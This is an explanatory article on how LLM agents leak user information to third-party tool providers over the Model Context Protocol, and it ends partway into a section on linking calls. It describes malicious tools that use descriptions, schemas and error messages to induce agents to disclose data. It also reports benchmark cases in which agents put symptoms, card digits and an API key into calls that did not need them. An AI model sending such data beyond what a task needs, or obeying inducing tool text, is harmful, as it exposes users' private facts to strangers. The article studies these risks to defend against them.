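# Information leakage through tool descriptions, call parameters and returned results in LLM agent systems

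## What a tool provider sees when an agent calls a tool

A large language model on its own can only produce text. To book a flight, read a calendar or look up a forecast, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs. An *agent* is a language model and its surrounding software, which together carry out a user's request by calling tools. Many of these are *third-party tools*, which run on servers controlled by someone other than the user or the company that operates the agent. That party, the *provider*, receives whatever the agent sends to the tool. Someone who asks an agent about a hospital appointment may therefore disclose a fact about their health to a weather company they have never dealt with.

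Before there was a common way for agents to call tools, they used ChatGPT's plugins and many one-off integrations, according to *MCP Tools*, a security guide by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for the software company Elastic. Since its release in November 2024, the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) has become the widely used open standard by which agents discover and call tools on separate servers. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July.

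### One call, step by step

*ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) begins with a user who asks an assistant for next Thursday's weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. Suppose the user has treatment there that day and the assistant is connected to a weather tool through MCP.

The application the user talks to, which MCP calls the "host", runs a separate client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server. The client can send a tools/list request before the user has asked anything, and this request contains nothing about any task. The server replies with an entry for each of its tools, made up of a name, a *tool description* in ordinary language, and a *schema*, a machine-readable list of the tool's input fields, with their types and whether each is required. The sample weather tool in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture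 overview* has the description "Get current weather information for any location worldwide" and one required field, location, which accepts a city name, an address or coordinates. To answer the question about Thursday, a tool would also need a date field.

An honest server does not tailor this list to the conversation. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification allows the list to change over time and to depend on the caller's permissions, but forbids it from varying between connections.

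The host then gathers the descriptions and schemas from all connected servers and gives them to the model (some hosts load only a selection at first). They become part of the model's *context*, which is all the input the model has at a given moment: the request, the conversation so far, memory, tool descriptions and earlier results. The provider's text is now in the same context as the user's words, but the provider cannot see that context.

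Next the model chooses a tool and fills in its fields with values, called *arguments*. In Li and Xu's example, the agent gives the location as "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Avenue, New York, NY 10065", although the tool needed only a city and a date. A full address is a valid value for a location field, so nothing has malfunctioned. Some clients would show the call to the user for approval, while others would go ahead without asking.

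The client sends the arguments to the server in a request named tools/call. The server runs the function and sends back a *returned result*, which may be data or an error message. The host adds it to the conversation, and the model reads it and writes the user an answer. With a forecast made up for the purpose, the whole exchange looks like this:

| Part of the exchange | Author | Direction | In the weather example |
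|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Provider | Provider to agent | Gives the forecast for any location |
| Schema | Provider | Provider to agent | Location (city, address or coordinates) and date, both required |
| Arguments | Agent | Agent to provider | The cancer centre's name and street address; next Thursday's date |
| Returned result | Provider | Provider to agent | New York, Thursday: 54°F, rain from noon |

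After the call, the provider has the name and address of a cancer hospital, a date, the forecast it gave and the time of the call. It does not have the user's question or any statement that somebody is ill, and the word "oncologist" never left the host. A visitor, a nurse or a delivery driver could have prompted the same call, but a patient is an obvious guess. The call scores 10 points under Li and Xu's scoring scheme for privacy cost, and would have scored none if the location had been "New York, NY".

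Each request also carries metadata alongside the arguments. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), every request must include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and should normally include the name and version of the client software. It may also include trace identifiers, which engineers use to follow one operation through several systems. None of this metadata describes the user's health, but some of it can help a provider link one call to another, as can a login if the tool requires one.

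MCP's current version is "stateless", meaning a server must process each request without inferring anything from earlier ones. This rule covers how the server's software handles requests and doesn't limit what a provider does with its logs afterwards. Paul D'Ambra, a product engineer quoted in the Model Context Protocol project's release post, welcomed the stateless design partly because it makes analytics easier to add to customers' MCP servers. Companies like to know how people use their products, and an ordinary usage log is enough to preserve the cancer centre's address.

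The provider normally doesn't see the conversation or the model's reasoning. The Model Context Protocol's design principles keep the full history with the host and hold that a server should not be able to "see into" other servers. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same boundary when it defines a *tool-call trace* as an ordered list of calls, T = (c₁, …, cₙ). Each call is a tuple cᵢ = (eᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ), where e is the server's address, t the tool's name and visible documentation, a the arguments and r the response. The trace excludes dialogue and internal reasoning unless the agent copies them into a call. The weather example is a trace with one call.

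### Evidence and inducement

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows only clients to send requests and only servers to answer them, though both may send one-way notifications. Within a tool call, facts about the user can therefore reach the provider only in what the client sends, which is the arguments and, to a small extent, the envelope. The description and the result travel from the provider to the client. The provider wrote the description before it had heard of this user and produced the result itself, so it is unclear how either could reveal anything new to the provider.

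A tool call is evidence about the user, because the provider learns from it that someone's task matched the tool's description. A call to a weather tool reveals almost nothing, because everyone wants to know the weather. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much of a user's request a server can reconstruct from its own records, gives the example of a tool named Heart_Healthy_Food_Recommender. A call to that tool suggests a worry about the heart even before the provider reads the arguments, which in the example list high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often agents call the tool for people with heart trouble than for people without it, so a call to a narrow medical tool reveals more than a call to a general one.

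Results help the provider interpret the arguments. Yao and colleagues describe a language-lookup tool that receives the country code BR. Someone reading the log might not be sure what the code stands for, but the returned word "Portuguese" points to Brazil. In the weather case, suppose the agent had sent coordinates instead of the address. A result that named the building there would identify the cancer centre in the log, so the provider would not need to look it up. Results are noisier evidence than arguments, however. Duan and colleagues note that they can include alternatives that do not describe the user, such as the nine hotels in a list of ten that the user never wanted.

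Tools can also *induce* an agent to send more information, because the model reads their descriptions and results, and that text affects what it sends next. The documentation's two sample weather tools show that this can happen without any ill intent. One has a location field for a "City name or zip code", while the other also accepts an address or coordinates. An agent with the cancer centre's address in its context has an obvious place to put it in the second tool and less reason to send it to the first. Beretta and colleagues observe that if a field's name implies that it is for background about the user's system, a helpful model may supply that background without any instruction in the description.

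A result can have the same effect one step later. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct mistakes, such as a wrong date format, and try again. However, a weather tool that rejected "New York" and asked for a street address would quite possibly get one on the second attempt, with the model treating the request as an ordinary correction.

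MCP also lets a server ask openly for more information. The server may answer a call with a result of type "input_required" that lists what it still needs, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. The specification illustrates this with a weather tool that requests the user's GitHub username. The example is only meant to show the message format, but nothing in the format checks whether a forecast needs a GitHub account. The request in the example is a form addressed to the user, who can question it, whereas an error message may go only to the model.

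Inducement always relies on a later message to carry the data out. A description can influence the first call and every call after it, while a result can influence only the calls that follow it. The tool that receives the data may not be the one whose text induced the leak. Beretta and colleagues point out that a description can steer the model's use of other tools even if the agent never calls the described tool, because the description has been in the context since the tools were listed.

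Evidence and inducement need different remedies. A filter that trims the weather call to "New York, NY" removes the hospital from the call, whether a field called for the address or the agent added it unprompted. The filter does not help with a call to the heart-food tool, because the choice of tool itself discloses the information.

### Who is watching, and with what intentions

A single provider is what Duan and colleagues call a local observer, which sees only the calls that the agent routes to its own server. A *gateway*, a relay or platform that handles all of an agent's calls, can learn much more. According to a figure that Li and Xu cite, one request can trigger 5 to 20 tool calls, and a gateway might see the weather call alongside a calendar entry for "chemotherapy" and a request for directions to York Avenue. If the user has a persistent identity, the gateway can also link traces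 from different days.

Duan and colleagues measured how much more an observer can infer about a user by seeing more of an agent's tool calls. They created 1,000 synthetic users with 17 attributes each, had agents run tasks for them on real MCP tools, and asked a language model to guess the attributes from the traces. Given only the list of attributes to guess, the model was right 17.97% of the time. Its accuracy was 24.24% with the calls visible to one server, 26.25% with all the calls in one task, and 32.77% with four linked tasks covering travel, health, shopping and career learning. These averages pool different sets of traces; in a paired comparison, going from one server to the whole task added 3.09 percentage points. Linking tasks seems to matter more than seeing every server within one task. Because the users are synthetic, the percentages don't estimate rates for real people.

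The current version of MCP adds an HTTP header containing the tool's name, which a gateway can read without opening the message body. A provider can also mark a field so that the client copies its value into a header, though the specification advises against this for passwords and personal data.

A *network observer*, such as an internet service provider, normally cannot read any of this because the traffic is encrypted. It sees which servers the agent contacts and when, and, as *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) stresses, the sizes of the packets. From a single weather call, it learns that someone contacted a weather service but sees no mention of the cancer centre. Li and Xu also count corporate proxies that decrypt the traffic as network observers, but such proxies are better thought of as gateways.

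Such an observer can infer much more when an agent generates more traffic. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 web domains for each query. From the domains, their order and their timing, an attacker's model recovered over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts, by the paper's own similarity measure, and up to 19 of 32 personal traits after several sessions. The attack assumes that the user has no VPN and that domain names are visible. For traffic between agents, *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) reports that an observer who saw only transport metadata identified which of nine kinds of task was being performed with a score of 0.67, where chance would give 0.11. Both experiments rely on a recognisable pattern of traffic, and neither examined a single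 tool call.

Providers in the same position can have different intentions. A *semi-honest provider* runs its tool correctly but keeps and analyses what it receives. Li and Xu mention profiling, resale and surveillance as possible motives. Such a provider returns an accurate forecast, and the user cannot tell its server from one that deletes every request. A *malicious tool* has a description, code or results designed to obtain data the tool does not need. It can exploit everything a semi-honest provider can, and it also deliberately induces the agent to disclose data.

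The boundary is less clear in practice than in the definitions. An honest developer might let a location field accept a full address because some customers want a forecast for their own street. This induces disclosure even though the developer isn't seeking sensitive information, and the schema may look the same as one written to collect it. Li and Xu, Yao and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues all build their threat models around observers who follow the protocol. Li and Xu also explicitly exclude prompt injection, in which a model reads planted text and follows it as if the user had written it. All three groups therefore measured what reaches a provider that has made no special effort to get it.

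## When sending information to a tool counts as a leak

A weather company needs to know which place the user is interested in to give a forecast, so not everything a provider receives should count as a leak. The word covers both a *broken rule*, where a tool receives a value it should not have, and a *gain in knowledge*, where the provider can guess something about the user better than before. Both happened when the weather company received the cancer centre's address, but either can happen alone. If an agent puts the user's phone number into a weather call, it breaks a rule, but a provider that already has the number learns nothing from it. Booking a taxi to the cancer centre breaks no rule, even though the taxi company learns a good deal about the user.

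*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), which presents a system for answering questions about confidential text, makes the same distinction with a hospital example. Someone asks how many patients got worse after starting a new HIV drug. The rules allow a researcher on an approved HIV study to ask this, but not a budget analyst with no access to HIV records. What the answer reveals is a separate concern, so even the researcher should not get an exact count if it could show whether a particular patient is in the group.

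### Measuring a gain in knowledge

The simplest measure of leakage compares how often an observer's best guess is right before and after seeing the information. Suppose a taxi company knows that a passenger has an appointment in one of four hospital departments, all equally likely, so its best guess is right one time in four. The agent has to tell the taxi which entrance to drive to. Oncology has its own entrance, and the other three departments share the main one.

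A quarter of passengers go to the oncology entrance, and for them the company's guess is now certain to be right. The other three quarters go to the main entrance, where a guess is right one time in three. On average the company is right with probability ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) gives the general form, where X is the secret and Y is what the observer sees:

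- before: V(X) = maxₓ P(x)
- after: V(X|Y) = Σᵧ P(y) maxₓ P(x|y)
- leakage: V(X|Y) / V(X)

Here the leakage is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, so the call doubled the company's average chance of guessing right. For an oncology patient the chance rose from 25% to 100%, but for everybody else it rose only from 25% to 33%.

The result also depends on which secret the observer wants to guess, and a user rarely knows that. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) deals with this by taking the worst case over everything an observer might want to compute from X. With only two possible entrances, the call can at most double the average chance of guessing any such secret.

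None of this arithmetic settles whether the agent should have made the call. The taxi needed the entrance.

### Contextual integrity

The usual starting point for rules on sharing information is *contextual integrity*, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In an early statement of it, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that information must be gathered and shared in ways that suit the context and follow its norms of distribution. These norms differ between a hospital and a shop, for example.

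*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters that a complete norm must specify. Four are whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it and what type it is. The fifth, the *transmission principle*, is the condition under which the information moves, such as consent, confidentiality or a legal requirement. The table compares a healthcare norm from *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) with the weather call.

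| Parameter | Referral to a specialist | Weather call |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Patient | User |
| Sender | Primary care physician | Agent, on the user's behalf |
| Recipient | Specialist | Weather company |
| Information type | Medical record | Name and address of a cancer centre |
| Transmission principle | The patient requests the referral | In exchange for a forecast |

The referral involves far more sensitive information than the weather call, but it is appropriate. Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information and explicitly rejects equating it with secrecy or data minimisation. She also rejects the idea that clicking "I agree" is enough to make any flow appropriate.

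Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then tests them against the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. Medical confidentiality serves the purposes of medicine because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. However, agents and their tools have few established norms to test. Nobody has a settled expectation, for example, about what software may tell a weather company on their behalf. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no obvious precursor and recommends mapping the five parameters and evaluating the flow directly, but an agent can hardly do that afresh for every call.

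### Minimum-necessary disclosure

Researchers have therefore mostly worked with a simpler rule, *minimum-necessary disclosure*, under which a tool should receive only the values that its part of the current task requires. The phrase comes from American health privacy law. Under that law, according to the US health department's guidance, *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, covered organisations must take reasonable steps to limit disclosures of health information to the minimum that the purpose requires.

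A minimum-necessary rule is much narrower than contextual integrity, and the American rule has exceptions where minimising would be a mistake. It does not apply to disclosures the patient has authorised, or to disclosures to a healthcare provider for treatment, presumably because a doctor can't always say in advance which detail will matter. The rule is best understood as one norm among many, suited to dealings with a company that the user has never heard of and that has one small job to do.

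Fu and Fu (2026), in *ArguShield*, turn the rule into three questions about each value in a proposed call. Did the value come from the user's current request or from somewhere else, such as a stored profile? Does the task need it? Is this tool an appropriate recipient? For example, the agent should not copy the user's home address into a hotel reservation just because the address is on file. Based on the answers, their system keeps the value, hides it or asks the user.

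An agent leaks a value when it sends the value to a tool that does not need it for its part of the current task, unless the user has chosen to send it anyway. If no attacker is involved, this is *oversharing*. If text written by a tool or an attacker led the agent to send the value, it is *induced disclosure*. How much a provider learns is a separate quantity, which can be large without a leak and zero when a value leaks.

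### The rule as a matrix

*ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the rule in a form that a program can check. It breaks the private information in a task into single facts, called private atoms, and gives each tool a stated purpose. A matrix A has a row for each fact and a column for each tool. An entry is 1 if the tool needs the fact for its purpose and 0 otherwise.

A small clinic shows how this works. The entries below agree with a larger healthcare matrix in the paper.

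| | Registration | Payment | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Symptom | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last digits of card | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent calls each tool once. It registers the patient with a phone number and the symptom, chest pain. It sends the card digits to the payment tool with the note "consultation for chest pain". Then it sends a text message confirming the appointment. For each fact and call, let D be 1 if the fact appears anywhere in the call's arguments and 0 otherwise. A call over-discloses a fact when D × (1 − A) equals 1, which happens here only for the symptom in the payment note.

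The table has five zeros, so the agent had five opportunities to send a fact where it did not belong, and it did so once. Hu and colleagues divide the number of such disclosures by the number of opportunities and call the result the field opportunity-normalized over-disclosure rate, or FOR, which is 20% here. If the text message had also mentioned chest pain, the FOR would have been 40%. Dividing by opportunities allows a fair comparison between short and long tasks, since a longer task offers more chances to over-disclose.

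The matrix leaves out a good deal of Nissenbaum's theory. It has no entry for "only if the patient agrees", a gap that Fu and Fu's option of asking the user fills. Each fact is either present or absent, so a city and a full street address need separate rows if the difference matters. The matrix also has a separate entry for each fact, so it doesn't account for two harmless facts that may together identify someone.

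### What nine agents did

ToolPrivacyBench contains 2,150 test cases. Hu and colleagues wrote 1,150 of them as synthetic business workflows in areas such as healthcare, tax and recruiting, and adapted the other 1,000 from existing tests of tool use. They ran nine agents, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on mock business systems that logged every argument they received. No one attacked the agents or tampered with the tools. The agents did not see the matrix. After each run, a detector searched the logs for each private fact's exact value, known aliases and listed paraphrases, and a second program checked every match against the matrix.

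An agent could avoid every leak by refusing to act, so the benchmark also scores usefulness. *TaskSuccess* is the geometric mean of three scores, which measure whether the agent reached the requested outcome, what share of the expected steps it completed, and what share of the necessary facts it delivered to the right tools. A very low score on any one of these sharply lowers the overall score. On the synthetic cases, the nine agents scored between 92.23 and 97.70 out of 100.

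The over-disclosure score, MT-POI, also runs from 0 to 100, with lower being better. It is the plain average of five rates: the FOR just described, a version weighted by each fact's sensitivity, an average taken tool by tool, a version that counts only free-text fields, and a version that counts only the middle steps of a workflow. On the same synthetic cases, the agents scored between 19.19 and 28.04. Because the score blends overlapping rates, a score of 28 does not mean that 28% of calls or users suffered a leak. The FOR alone, which ranged from 16.50% to 28.58%, is easier to interpret.

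There is only weak evidence of a trade-off in which more useful agents leak more. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-plus tied for the highest TaskSuccess and had over-disclosure scores above 27, which fits that pattern. But GPT-5.5 came within a point of them on TaskSuccess with an over-disclosure score of 20.39, and GLM 5.1 had nearly the lowest TaskSuccess and the worst over-disclosure.

Agents leaked forbidden facts more often in tickets, which are work items that staff pick up later, than in handoffs, which are messages that pass a case to another team. The FOR for tickets was 51.43%, meaning that agents took more than half of their opportunities to put a forbidden fact into a ticket. For handoffs, it was 34.79%. Much of this leakage went through free text. More than 80% of the non-empty fields named "message", "description" or "work_notes" contained at least one fact that the recipient should not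 have had.

In one healthcare case, GPT-5.5 largely respected the boundaries through registration and clinical processing, but then wrote an administrative summary containing the patient's name, phone number, symptom, department, insurance type and card digits. In a software case, it repaired the damage from an exposed API key, a password that one program uses to access another, and then copied the key into the handoff to the engineering team. If the agent had already replaced the key, the old one no longer worked, so including it broke the rule but didn't reveal a useful secret. The same handoff included the address of the production database, which was presumably still useful.

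These rates are uncertain because Hu and colleagues checked only representative serious cases by hand and give no overall accuracy figure for their detector. The true rates would be higher if it missed paraphrases and lower if it made false matches. More importantly for third-party tools, many of the tickets and handoffs stay inside one organisation, and a symptom in a hospital's internal ticket is a different matter from a symptom in a stranger's database. Agents probably also tend to treat everything learned so far as material for the next message when they call third-party tools. Hu and colleagues present the benchmark as a controlled audit, not as an estimate of how often real systems leak.

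### Sensitive, therefore a leak?

Sending the symptom to the clinic's registration tool was not a leak, even though the symptom is the most sensitive fact in the example, because the clinic needs it to send the patient to the right doctor. A filter that removed every medical term from every call would score very well on secrecy but make the agent useless for healthcare. It would also fail to stop the phone number from reaching the payment tool, because a phone number isn't a medical term. Nissenbaum objects on these grounds to any account that makes privacy depend only on whether information is "sensitive".

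Leaks are harder to judge when the user volunteered the value. The user in the weather example mentioned the oncologist and the cancer centre to explain which part of New York they meant, but didn't ask the agent to tell anyone else. Fu and Fu give weight to the fact that a value came from the current request, but it must still pass the tests of task and recipient before their system releases it without asking. If the user says "tell the restaurant I'm diabetic", passing that on is not a leak. The booking tool may not strictly need to know, but the user has decided to disclose it, much as a patient can authorise a disclosure under the American health rule.

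### Necessary, therefore harmless?

The taxi to the oncology entrance shows the problem with this inference. The address was necessary, the matrix entry is 1, and the taxi company can be certain which department the passenger is visiting.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024) dealt with a similar situation, in which a German pharmacy sold medicines through Amazon. Customers entered their name, delivery address and product details, all of which the pharmacy needed to fill the order. The court held that this was health data, even for medicines that need no prescription, because someone could deduce a customer's state of health from it. This applied even though the medicine was only probably for the person who ordered it. The seller has to explain what it does with the data and obtain explicit consent. In Nissenbaum's terms, the ruling does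 not change the recipient or the information, but sets a condition on the transmission.

The matrix does not capture traits inferred from permitted values. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which analysed purchase records to identify pregnant customers. A shop has to know what it sells to whom, so every entry would be 1 and the over-disclosure rate would be zero. Nissenbaum argues that a company's right to hold purchase records does not settle whether it may infer a pregnancy from them. Any violation would happen on the provider's side, after a legitimate sale. Nissenbaum is "increasingly persuaded" that the theory needs a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the data. An agent cannot check such a parameter by inspecting its own calls.

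*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues against the conclusion that distinctions between types of data are pointless because AI can infer anything from anything. Many impressive claims about inference, it argues, come from forcing a complicated human trait to fit data that barely represents it. The paper does accept that inference undermines any rule based on data type alone. It is sensible to measure the gain in inference for each trait. Duan and colleagues measured real gains from tool calls, but these were far from enough to infer everything about a person.

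### Who decides what is necessary

A tool's provider is the first to decide what information is necessary, because it writes the schema and marks fields as required. This determines what the software will accept, but it doesn't show that the service needs the value. The French railway company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Mr" or "Ms" to buy a ticket online, and in 2021 the French data protection authority found nothing wrong with it. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-394/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It found that a title was not "objectively indispensable" for a train journey, since the company could use a greeting that fits everyone. An agent would still have had to fill in the field to buy the ticket.

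American health law gives more of the decision to the sender. HHS allows an organisation to rely on certain requesters, such as public officials or other organisations under the same law, to judge what information is necessary, provided that reliance is reasonable. The sender can always decide for itself instead. By analogy, a "required" label from an unknown provider would count as a request that the agent may refuse.

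In ToolPrivacyBench, the researchers decided which facts each tool should receive. To see how far these labels depended on who wrote them, two annotators independently relabelled 21,994 pairs of facts and tools from 215 cases. Their raw agreement was 93.1%, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was high, but both annotators worked from the same guideline. In doubtful cases, the benchmark's rule was that general tickets and handoffs should receive only status, priority, routing and next steps. A patient might well want a handoff to mention their chest pain, so that they don't have to explain it to each new member of staff. The high leak rates for tickets and handoffs therefore depend partly on the researchers' choice of rule.

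## What a provider can infer from ordinary calls

Even when an agent follows the minimum-necessary rule in every call, a semi-honest provider can use a language model to infer information about each user from its logs.

Yao and colleagues tried to infer the user's request from ordinary calls, while Duan and colleagues tried to infer lasting facts about the user, such as age, religion and occupation. The main success rates were over 85% for requests and about 26% for personal facts, but they measure such different things that the gap means little.

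### Recovering the request

Yao and colleagues' system, IntentMiner, analyzes a log one call at a time. A language model first uses the tool's name and description to infer what the user wants. It then refines that inference using the call's arguments and the schema's required fields. Next it checks the inference against the returned result and revises it if necessary. After the last call, the model merges its inferences into one statement of what the user was trying to do.

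In the heart-food example, the user asked for suitable foods and a week-long diet plan. The tool's name is enough for a first guess, and the arguments add the user's three medical conditions and a preference for fish and vegetables. A result listing low-salt fish dishes would fit that guess without changing it. The agent then called a diet planner. From the two calls, IntentMiner correctly inferred that the user wanted to manage all three conditions through diet.

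The call to the diet planner also gave the user's age as 45, along with a weight, height and activity level. None of these appears in the request that Yao and colleagues print. The agent may have taken them from earlier in the conversation or made them up, but the provider receives them either way, so its log can contain more about a user than the request that led to the call.

Yao and colleagues tested the system on ToolACE, a collection of simulated conversations between users, agents and tools. It covers 26,507 tools, and 1,043 of its 11,300 conversations include tool calls. Three language models not used in the attack judged whether each recovered intent matched the original request, and the score is the share of yes judgments.

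| Model doing the inference | Share of intents judged correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.855 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.836 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.832 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3 | 0.732 |

The "over 85%" in the paper's abstract is the best of these six results, and the average is 81%. But all six models are now old, and a provider could probably do better with a current one.

A provider could infer most of what IntentMiner does by giving the same models simpler prompts. Yao and colleagues report that IntentMiner improves on such prompts by an average of 16.73%, which puts the simpler prompts' score at around 0.7. The simpler prompts were also about as good as IntentMiner at picking out names and places.

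These scores come from fairly easy material. One user asks for a list of upcoming Azure events, starting with the first page, and IntentMiner infers that the user wants a list of future Azure events. The call contains nearly the same information as the request. The attacker also sees every call that served the request, as if one company ran all the tools. When several companies each run one tool, each provider has less information to infer from. Few of the conversations are sensitive. Only 204 of the 11,300 contain the word "health", and some of those are about the environment.

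The score can also understate what a provider has learned. In another of the paper's examples, a lawyer asks for help with a negotiation over a software licence. The recovered intent is general, roughly to plan a strategy that reflects the client's priorities. But the call arguments would be much more useful to the other side in the negotiation, because they list those priorities in order, starting with a non-disclosure agreement, and include the terms already agreed, such as an upfront price of $10,000.

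### Recovering the person

A request for a list of Azure events reveals little about the person who made it. To see how much calls do reveal, Duan and colleagues built PrivacyTrace, the set of 1,000 synthetic people with four tasks each described earlier. A language model that can see a person's whole profile writes a plausible task for that person and then plays the user. The agent sees only the conversation. Using real MCP tools from 25 servers, the agent made 67,950 calls across the 4,000 tasks, about 17 per task.

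The attacking model must give a value for all 17 attributes, even those it has no evidence for. Under this requirement, it got 26.25% right from one task's calls, compared with 17.97% for blind guessing.

Four of the 17 attributes are identifiers: name, email address, phone number and government ID. The attacker recovered only 35 of 16,000 identifiers, 34 names and one phone number. Its success rate on the other 13 attributes works out at about 34%, compared with at most 23.5% for blind guessing.

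The near absence of recovered identifiers isn't very reassuring, because the model that wrote the tasks was told to leave identifiers out. Booking a real flight requires a name and usually an email address. The experiment shows that a model can rarely infer a name from someone's travel plans and shopping, but it doesn't test whether agents send names to providers.

The attacker was most accurate on citizenship (57.73%), religion (50.03%) and ethnicity (49.85%), and it named the right current city 38.40% of the time. Guessing alone would achieve some of this accuracy. China accounts for about 27% of the simulated population, so always answering "Chinese" would get roughly that share of citizenships right, about half the attacker's rate.

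A provider can also infer some of these attributes from others. When an agent looks up a bus stop in Lahore, it reveals a city, which makes the user's citizenship, ethnicity and religion much easier to guess.

Duan and colleagues tested this kind of chain with a two-stage attack. In stage one, the model reads the calls and fills in only the attributes for which it finds evidence. It filled in about three per task and was right 45.90% of the time. In stage two, the model sees only this partial profile and guesses the remaining attributes. It got 21.78% of them right, compared with 18.48% for blind guessing, so the profile improved the guesses even though more than half of its entries were wrong. Overall, the two-stage attack scored 25.83%, almost the same as the single-stage version.

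The 45.90% figure is perhaps the most useful one here for judging the danger to an individual, because even where the attacker thought it had evidence, it was wrong more often than right. A profile made from one task would therefore be a poor guide to any particular person. A company that sells advertising to thousands of people might tolerate such errors, but a user it wrongly marks as ill or bankrupt might object strongly.

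The attack would also be cheap. Running it on all 4,000 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $46.49, or about one cent per task. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, at 27.78%, but cost $1,079.88. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 28.32%, and cost $155.13.

### Can synthetic users stand in for real ones?

DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote PrivacyTrace's tasks, simulated the users, ran the agent and carried out the main attack. If the model stereotypes what a Nigerian nurse buys, it could write that stereotype into the shopping task and then recognize it in the calls.

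As attackers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both did better than DeepSeek on tasks that DeepSeek had written, so the main result doesn't depend on one model recognising patterns in its own writing. However, language models are trained on much the same text, and this comparison wouldn't detect a stereotype that they all share.

Duan and colleagues generated 100,000 candidate profiles and selected the final 1,000 to match statistics for 26 countries on age, income, education, religion and other traits. This makes the mix of people plausible, but it doesn't show that a real person with a given profile would make the requests the model wrote for them. The researchers acknowledge this and call for tests with consenting users.

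The error could go in either direction. Real people may be less typical of their religion or occupation than model-generated ones, which would make them harder to profile. But they also use agents for months and type in their names, which could make them easier to profile.

### Which part of a call gives most away

Duan and colleagues repeated the attack with parts of the record missing.

| What the attacker saw | Attributes right |
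|---|---|
| No calls, only the list of attributes | 17.97% |
| Server and tool metadata, and the order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus arguments | 27.71% |
| The same, plus results but no arguments | 24.54% |
| Everything | 26.25% |

Adding arguments to metadata and order raises the score by 13.18 percentage points, and adding results instead raises it by 10.01. The full record scored 1.46 points lower than the version without results, and far below the 37.72% it would have reached if the two gains were additive.

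Overlap between arguments and results is part of the explanation. A weather call that asks about Lahore returns a forecast for Lahore, so an attacker who already has the argument learns little from the result. This overlap can explain why results add nothing, but not why they made the attack worse. Extra evidence can't lower the best achievable success rate, the V(X|Y) defined earlier, because an ideal attacker can always ignore it.

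So the drop reflects something about the model doing the attack. The model is most likely distracted by the results, which include hotels the user didn't book and products they didn't buy. Technical failures can't explain the drop, because they affected only 11 of the 4,000 tasks and could have lowered the attack's score by at most 0.28 points.

In the table, an attacker that saw only metadata and the order of calls did 3.44 points worse than blind guessing, even though it could have matched blind guessing by ignoring that information. It may have read too much into weak evidence and given up safe answers for more interesting ones.

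The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The blind-guessing prompt asks for the single most likely value of every attribute, while the attack prompt asks the model to infer the person from a record. In the 55 of 4,000 tasks with no visible calls, the model got 130 of 935 attributes right (13.9%) with the attack prompt, close to the 14.53% it achieved with metadata. Fifty-five tasks are too few to settle the matter. If the wording is the cause, the metadata was more unhelpful than misleading, and the comparison with blind guessing understates what the full record contributed.

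Yao and colleagues call the analysis of a tool's purpose "the most essential dimension" of their attack, which seems to conflict with the finding that this evidence is worse than having none.

A provider can infer more about a user's request than about the user's personal attributes, mostly because a tool's description says what task the tool performs, and the request is about that task. If an agent calls a tool that lists a country's languages, the tool's purpose reveals nearly the whole request, with only the country missing. It reveals almost nothing about the user's religion or income.

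Tool choice also reveals little in PrivacyTrace because every synthetic person has exactly one health task, one shopping task and so on, so using a health tool doesn't distinguish one person from another. Outside the benchmark, people often look for heart-friendly recipes because they have heart trouble or live with someone who does. The 14.53% is therefore not evidence that choosing a specialised tool is harmless.

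Yao and colleagues' results are also less one-sided than their phrase suggests. They removed the tool's purpose, the arguments and the results in turn, and each removal cut the share of correct intents by 13.97% to 21.88%. Removing the arguments particularly affected details, lowering the share of names and places recovered by 18% to 20%. For a question about the languages of Brazil, the system without arguments inferred only that the user was interested in "a specific country". In both studies, arguments mattered a great deal for recovering details.

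Limiting what the provider of a general-purpose tool learns should start with the arguments. The servers that leaked most in PrivacyTrace included geocoding, flight search, web search, weather and time services. People routinely connect agents to such services, and their questions to them contain many places and dates.

### Linking calls across servers and tasks

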